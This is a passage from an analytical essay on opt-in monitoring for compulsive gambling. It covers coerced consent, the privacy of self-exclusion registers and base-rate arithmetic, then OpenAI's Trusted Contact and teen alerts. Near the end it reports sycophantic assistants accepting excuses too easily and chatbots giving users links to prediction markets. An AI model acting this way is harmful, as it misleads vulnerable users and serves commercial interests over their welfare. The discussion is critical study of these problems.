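Pressure can lead people who lack insight to sign up, because other people sometimes notice the problem first. Tjernberg, Helgesson and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Users’ Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder*, interviewed 15 people who had used Spelpaus. Family influenced some participants' decision to sign up. One participant had failed to get a debt settlement because the application required a year of self-exclusion, and was thinking of self-excluding for that long to try again.

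Tjernberg and colleagues argue that people who self-exclude to satisfy a relative or an authority may not have made the same commitment as people who decide for themselves. They interviewed too few people to say how common this is. Encouragement is common, and 41% of the Australians studied by Pickering and colleagues said a counsellor's recommendation was one of their reasons for joining. People are free to refuse a recommendation, but a clinic puts them under pressure if it won't treat them unless they join the register.

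Whether pressure undermines consent depends on how bad the consequences of refusing would be and whether the other person has any right to impose them. A wife may leave a husband who keeps gambling away the rent, so if she says she will go unless he self-excludes, his choice is unpleasant but still his own. A debt authority has a fair reason to ask for evidence that an applicant won't run up the same debts again. An employer who threatens to sack a warehouse worker unless he lets software watch his bank account has no comparable right to monitor the worker's private spending.

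A defendant will probably agree to monitoring if a judge offers it instead of prison, but it is still a punishment. It should have a fixed length and a right of appeal, and the company that runs it shouldn't treat the defendant's signature as a voluntary sign-up.

Consent to monitoring is especially doubtful when the person applying the pressure also receives the alerts. A controlling partner could insist on being the contact and use the alerts to keep track of someone's money. BetStop tells supporters when a user tries to cancel early. This helps users who chose their supporters freely, but it would make it harder for someone with a controlling partner to leave the scheme. A scheme can reduce the risk by asking users in private whether they want a contact and letting them remove one without notifying the contact.

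Pressure also changes what a sign-up is evidence of. If a wife finds the credit card bills and insists that her husband sign up, his registration may be very good evidence of a compulsion, because it draws on what she knows, but it is poor evidence that he wants to stop. A flag on his account could therefore be accurate even though there is little reason to say it carries out his wishes.

When everyone is pressured to sign up, signing up is not evidence that a person has a compulsion or wants to stop. If an employer makes all its staff register, for example, a detector's flags are no more accurate than if the employer had monitored everyone without asking.

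Singapore is more open about excluding gamblers who haven't asked for it. Relatives can apply to the authorities for an order that excludes a family member from casinos. In interviews reviewed by Selin and Kauppila, relatives said they felt relieved, though the gambler could still bet elsewhere. These orders need a justification that doesn't rely on the gambler's consent.

### The register as a sensitive record

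A self-exclusion register is in effect a list of people who have probably had trouble with gambling. An unlicensed casino could use it to find customers, and a lender could use it to refuse them loans. In a custody dispute, a father's decision to seek help could become evidence against him. The register would also expose people who had signed up as a precaution or because a relative insisted.

Fear of exposure seems to put people off joining. A quarter of the Australians who delayed joining said they had worried about privacy. Even among people who had joined, 29% named the privacy of their personal information as an unhelpful feature, more than named any other. *Qualitative Experience of Self-Exclusion Programs*, a review, also lists lack of privacy and confidentiality among the barriers and limitations of existing schemes. In the British interviews, one woman who scored 8 on the PGSI worried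 that someone at a support group would recognise her and tell her family.

These studies record fear of exposure, not actual leaks, and the numbers are small (the quarter is nine people). They may still underestimate the effect, because a survey of people who joined leaves out anyone whom fear kept from joining.

People who trust an organisation to keep its records secure may also be deterred by what it openly plans to do with them. Gamstop keeps telling operators about a past exclusion for seven years after a person leaves. Bearing Arms suggests that opponents of the firearm lists worry less about lost sales than about whether people can get their gun rights back.

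A block needs very little data, since the operator only has to know whether a customer is on the register. Requested monitoring creates a more revealing record, possibly including every night on which the system flagged the user as having lost control. A bank that offers it should keep those flags away from the staff who decide on loans and delete them after a short period. It should also tell customers about these safeguards before they sign up, so that the safeguards can reassure them.

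### Ways to reach more people

A company could ask every user to choose whether they want monitoring, instead of hiding the option in a menu. This would reach people who don't know the option exists or who keep putting off signing up. It would do less for people who don't recognise that they have a problem, because they can say no. Some people would also say yes carelessly, as many did in the commitment experiments.

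Suppose a prompt led 60% of gamblers with a compulsion and 20% of the rest to opt in, in a group of 100,000 gamblers of whom 4% have a compulsion. The detector from the earlier examples would find 48% of all cases, with a precision of 67%. At the opt-in rates from the later Swedish survey, 38% and 4.6%, it would find only 30% of cases, but with a precision of 85%. The prompt may well be worth the extra false alerts if each alert is a private message to the user, but it is harder to justify if alerts go to relatives.

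A man who declines to sign up when he opens an account might say yes three months later, after a bad weekend. The company could ask again occasionally, as long as saying no remains just as easy and the company doesn't treat a refusal as a symptom.

Another approach is to give everyone mild protection and offer stronger measures on request. A betting site could show all its customers their yearly losses and make everyone wait ten minutes before a third deposit in one night. Customers who wanted more could ask for alerts or a block. The mild measures don't require customers to recognise that they have a problem, or the site to keep a register. They also can't wrongly label anyone as compulsive, because they apply to everyone.

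Selin and Kauppila say that population-wide measures, such as limits on where gambling is available, have stronger evidence than self-exclusion. In one study they reviewed, most of the gamblers interviewed were relieved when gambling machines closed, although some moved online. Pattani (2026), in *It's Hard To Predict Who Will Be Suicidal*, reports that some experts in suicide prevention likewise prefer broad protections that don't depend on an individual's risk. But closing gambling machines is a much bigger step than a ten-minute wait, so this evidence doesn't show that the mildest measures would work. Population-wide measures also inconvenience many people who have no problem, which is a reason to keep them mild.

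A company could also run a detector on everyone and invite the people it flags to sign up. Some gamblers would welcome this, as those in the German study wanted staff to spot people with problems early and speak to them. Tjernberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that unsolicited motivational phone calls can reduce betting among people with hazardous habits, and that people generally find them acceptable. Tjernberg and colleagues also point out that if signing up for self-exclusion triggered a call, some people might be less willing to sign up.

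Running the detector before inviting people to opt in doesn't by itself make the system more accurate. In the same group of 100,000, it would flag 3,200 people correctly and 4,800 wrongly. If 38% of those it flagged correctly and 4.6% of those it flagged wrongly accepted the invitation, about 1,210 people with a compulsion and 220 without one would sign up. The system would then catch 30% of cases with 85% precision, the same as when people opt in first. The invitation helps only if it persuades people who would never have signed up on their own, which it may do, particularly if it shows them something they hadn't noticed.

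But the detector would have to examine the records of all 100,000 people, not just the roughly 5,900 who would have opted in. Most of the invitations would go to people without a compulsion, and nobody would have agreed to the screening. An invitation is much less intrusive than a blocked payment or a message to someone's sister, but it requires the same monitoring.

This objection is weaker for a betting company that already analyses its customers' bets for signs of harm, since the invitation adds little to that monitoring. It is much stronger for a service that would have to start reading private messages to decide whom to invite, so such a service would do better to invite everyone.

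## Opt-in monitoring in AI assistants

OpenAI already runs automated checks on what people type into ChatGPT, whether or not they have asked to be monitored. In May 2026 it added Trusted Contact, which lets an adult choose someone for ChatGPT to alert if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. Signing up mostly changes who is told when the software flags a user, because the checks run either way.

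Once the chosen person has accepted, a flag first triggers a warning to the user, which suggests ways to start a conversation with the contact. Human reviewers then assess the flag, and if they share the concern, the contact receives a short message. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour. Either the user or the contact can withdraw at any time.

### Which steps depend on signing up

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, a policy page from May 2026, says that the company monitors activity on its services with automated tools and human review. This monitoring doesn't depend on users opting in. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the tools check prompts, uploads and ChatGPT's replies. Both pages are mainly about content that breaks OpenAI's rules, so they don't prove that the tools look for distress in every user.

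An OpenAI spokesperson said in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) that when ChatGPT detects suicidal thoughts and significant distress in a typed conversation, it "may" tell the user to set up Trusted Contact. It could only do that if it was already checking for distress in people who hadn't signed up for the feature.

ChatGPT can also connect warning signs from separate conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of risk. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. It presents them as part of how ChatGPT works, not as something users switch on.

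| Step | Adult with a trusted contact | Adult without one |
|---|---|---|
| Software looks for signs of self-harm | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT may keep notes on earlier signs of risk | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT suggests helplines | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT warns that it may notify someone the user chose | Yes | No |
| Staff review a conversation about self-harm | Yes, after the warning | Unclear |
| A friend or relative gets a message | If reviewers agree | No |

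OpenAI's pages are hard to reconcile on when people can review a user's conversations. OpenAI promises on its Trusted Contact help page that a conversation won't go to human review unless the user has seen the warning, but its moderation policy allows staff to review flagged content from any user. The promise probably covers only reviews that could lead to a message to the contact.

So ChatGPT also watches some people who haven't asked it to. Some of this is unavoidable, since a chatbot has to process a message to answer it, and few people would object if it recognised that someone needed help. Keeping a note about that message for later conversations is closer to monitoring.

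When users sign up, they consent to a message being sent to someone else, a step they can't undo. The scanning needs a different justification. Preventing suicide is a strong one, but it doesn't justify searching everyone's messages for compulsive betting. An assistant could still keep a narrower version of the promise by looking for signs of a compulsion only in the messages of people who ask for this. Because other software already scans the same messages, this would reduce users' privacy less than introducing scanning for the first time, but it would still produce a new and sensitive judgement about them.

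Khaleej Times' press investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. As a result, the company did not realise how many disturbing conversations were taking place. A service that monitored only volunteers would similarly miss such conversations among users who had not opted in.

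### A very low base rate

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It estimates the same percentage for signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some people counted in more than one group.

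OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users. If the earlier percentages still held, about 1.35 million people a week would show signs of suicidal planning, and about as many would show signs of emotional attachment.

The percentages are rough. OpenAI warns that with such rare events, small differences in measurement can change the results a lot. For example, if software wrongly flagged 0.1% of users, those mistakes could account for two-thirds of an estimate of 0.15%.

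At this base rate, the detector from the earlier examples, with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, would correctly flag about 1.1 million of the 900 million users each week and wrongly flag about 45 million, so only 2% of its flags would be right. Even for half its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in 830 of the people who weren't at risk. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

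Opting in would make flags more accurate, but not accurate enough. If people at risk were 6 to 8 times as likely as others to sign up, as problem gamblers were in the Swedish surveys, the share of flags that were correct would rise to between 13% and 16%. If reviewers then confirmed 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the mistaken ones, between 56% and 63% of the messages to contacts would be justified, compared with 18% if the same process covered everyone.

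If 2% of ordinary users signed up, and people at risk were eight times as likely to, the team would still receive about 1.1 million flags a week. A small team couldn't review each one within an hour, so OpenAI's real detector must wrongly flag far fewer than 5% of users. It may do that by being very accurate, or by flagging only the most blatant cases.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that couldn't keep up with disturbing messages. It shows that review capacity can be a limit, though this may not be the team behind Trusted Contact.

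### Who signs up for Trusted Contact

OpenAI hasn't published figures that would replace these guesses. Its spokesperson told NPR in 2026 that the feature had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. The launch post and help page warn that no system is perfect but give no error rates.

Many users may not know that the feature exists. NPR's reporter had never seen it mentioned in ChatGPT, nor had her editor or several other users they asked. A colleague who opened a new account wasn't told about it during sign-up. When she asked ChatGPT's voice mode about it, the chatbot at first suggested she was thinking of a different app.

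Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that Trusted Contact would ideally be offered to all users before they are in an emergency. If most of them accepted, signing up would be almost no indication of who was at risk, as with the phone limits that 89% of people set. That is probably acceptable for Trusted Contact, because a missed case could end in a death, while a false alarm usually leads to an awkward phone call.

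If ChatGPT suggested Trusted Contact only after detecting distress, the people who signed up would be at much higher risk. But the calculation shouldn't count the sign-up and the next flag as independent evidence, because the same mistake can lead to both. Suppose a novelist asks for help with a suicidal character, and ChatGPT suggests Trusted Contact because it thinks she is describing her own feelings. If she accepts, her next chapter may well set off the detector again.

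People who have lived with suicidal thoughts seem to see the appeal of deciding in advance. In focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, members of peer support groups wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. But another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others. Someone who has never told anyone about suicidal thoughts may be reluctant to name a contact just because a chatbot suggests it.

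### Alerts and reminders that teenagers don't request

The closest evidence about missed cases comes from the parental alerts that OpenAI built Trusted Contact on. A parent links their account to a teenager's and may receive a notice if the teenager seems to be in acute distress. According to The Decoder, teenagers can't change the parental settings, and parents are notified if the link is removed. By contrast, an adult who uses Trusted Contact can remove the contact.

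In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT with extra protections that are on by default. OpenAI places people in it automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. Parents with linked accounts can also receive alerts about eating disorders.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new linked accounts without triggering an alert. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that wants OpenAI to keep under-18s off ChatGPT for now. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes some of the tests, in which conversations lasting 15 minutes, 30 minutes and an hour triggered no alert.

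OpenAI objected that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have finished too early. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report. It said alerts arrived only for accounts that had built up weeks of sensitive conversations.

If the alerts were active and caught even a quarter of such conversations, the chance of getting none from a dozen accounts would be about 3%. But if OpenAI is right about the delay, many of those accounts weren't a fair test. Even then, the delay is a serious fault if nobody tells parents about it, since some will link accounts because they are worried about their child that night.

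Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives another, less useful figure from the tests, because it counts individual prompts and one alert could be enough for a conversation with dozens of them.

Only accounts with a long history produced alerts, which would be consistent with a high alert threshold. A high threshold reduces false alarms but makes the system slow to detect a new crisis. Trusted Contact may have the same weakness, though nobody has published a comparable test of it.

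Break reminders avoid the problem of accuracy because they don't depend on judging the user's state of mind. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes reminders to take a break during very long sessions, and teenagers now receive them more often. In its first report on teenage use, published in October 2026, OpenAI said that in nearly half of the conversations where teenagers received a reminder, they paused or left within five minutes.

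Many of the users who stopped after a reminder might have stopped anyway. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that teenagers use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day on average, and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break. To find out whether the reminders work, OpenAI would need to compare conversations of the same length with and without a reminder.

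### What carries over to compulsion

A version of Trusted Contact for gambling could keep much of the design, including warning the user before notifying anyone else. The message to the contact would leave out what the user bet on.

Human review would help less with compulsive gambling than with suicide risk. Someone who writes about a plan to kill himself has usually given a reviewer something definite to assess. A reviewer who sees that a man made seven gambling deposits after midnight learns little that the software hadn't already detected, and still can't tell whether he could have stopped. To find out more, the reviewer would have to read his private messages, and the extra accuracy might not justify the loss of privacy.

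The timing is different too. A life-threatening emergency can justify waking the man's sister at 2 a.m., but a $60 deposit usually can't. If his third deposit triggered a flag and the review took an hour, he could make several more before she heard anything, and she would probably be asleep. An immediate message to him would be more useful, with a note to her in the morning if he had asked for one.

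OpenAI's estimate for emotional attachment comes closer to measuring compulsion than its estimate for suicidal planning does, because it includes people who may be neglecting relationships or obligations for ChatGPT. But someone deeply attached to a chatbot can still be able to stop using it, and may be quite happy with the attachment. Trusted Contact doesn't cover emotional attachment. OpenAI instead trains the model to encourage these users to spend time with other people, which doesn't require notifying anyone.

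### What an assistant can add

An assistant can combine information that a bank or a betting site has only part of. This information might show that a user's betting deposits follow arguments with his sister, or that he has been asking about loans. It might also show that he works nights and budgets for his tennis bets, which would make the same deposits less worrying.

Combining this information can also spread a mistake. OpenAI's evaluations gave safety summaries an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which is good but leaves room for errors. If a man described his brother borrowing money to gamble and the assistant noted it as the man's own behaviour, it might treat the man's deposits as suspicious for weeks. Users who ask for monitoring should therefore be able to read and correct the notes about them.

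The assistant can also ask about a flag before acting on it. If the man explains that he is betting with a friend's birthday money, the assistant may drop the flag. But he may give the same explanation on a night when he can't stop. A sycophantic assistant, which tends to tell people what they want to hear, would accept it too easily. In 2025 OpenAI listed sycophancy among the problems it was working on.

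Long conversations are another weak point. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on. By October, however, it estimated that its newest models were over 95% reliable in challenging long conversations about self-harm. A betting session can last for hours, and the user may argue against his own rule throughout. Ordinary software should therefore count the deposits and send the alerts, leaving the chatbot to talk to him about them.

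Users also need to know where the monitoring applies. OpenAI told NPR in September 2026 that Trusted Contact wasn't yet available in voice mode. Someone who had set it up by typing could easily assume that it also covered spoken conversations.

OpenAI's Study Hours feature lets teenagers or their parents choose times when ChatGPT opens in Study Mode, which guides students through a problem instead of giving them the answer. This resembles a commitment device, but it is weaker because a default is easier to escape than a block. An adult version could let someone choose on a Sunday afternoon to have ChatGPT close at midnight for the rest of the week, with a day's delay before any change took effect.

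### A company that benefits from more use

An AI company has a conflict of interest if a user asks for help using its product less. The heaviest users may be its most loyal customers, and every flag gives one of them a reason to leave. OpenAI said in 2025 that its goal wasn't to hold people's attention and that it didn't measure success by time spent.

OpenAI's handling of break reminders is a reason for some doubt. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, another copy of the press investigation, reports that safety researchers studied heavy users and then suggested reminders for people in very long sessions. The company didn't act on the idea for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected. According to three employees, some people at the company thought the study was too small and poorly designed. They may have been right,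 so the delay doesn't prove that OpenAI put usage first. But a reminder takes little effort to add and is easy to dismiss, so the company could have tried it without waiting for strong evidence.

OpenAI also has incentives to be cautious about suicide risk. It faces a group of mental health lawsuits in California, and missing a suicide risk could do it far more damage than sending an unnecessary alert. It has no comparable reason to flag someone who spends six hours a day with ChatGPT but never mentions self-harm. Requested monitoring for overuse would therefore be safer if another company ran it, or at least if it followed rules that the provider can't quietly relax.

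An AI company is better placed than a bookmaker to monitor gambling because it doesn't normally keep the money users lose, but it can still have a financial interest in their spending. ChatGPT shows products with links to buy them when a question suggests the user wants to shop, and chatbots from all the leading providers have given people direct links to prediction markets. An assistant that has agreed to monitor a user's betting should at least stop giving them links to places to bet.

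Outsiders can't check for this kind of bias without data. OpenAI could publish how many people use Trusted Contact, how many flags reach reviewers and how many alerts it sends. It could also ask users afterwards whether the alert was right. Users who were never flagged would be harder to study, but the company could ask volunteers about recent crises and check whether its software had detected them.
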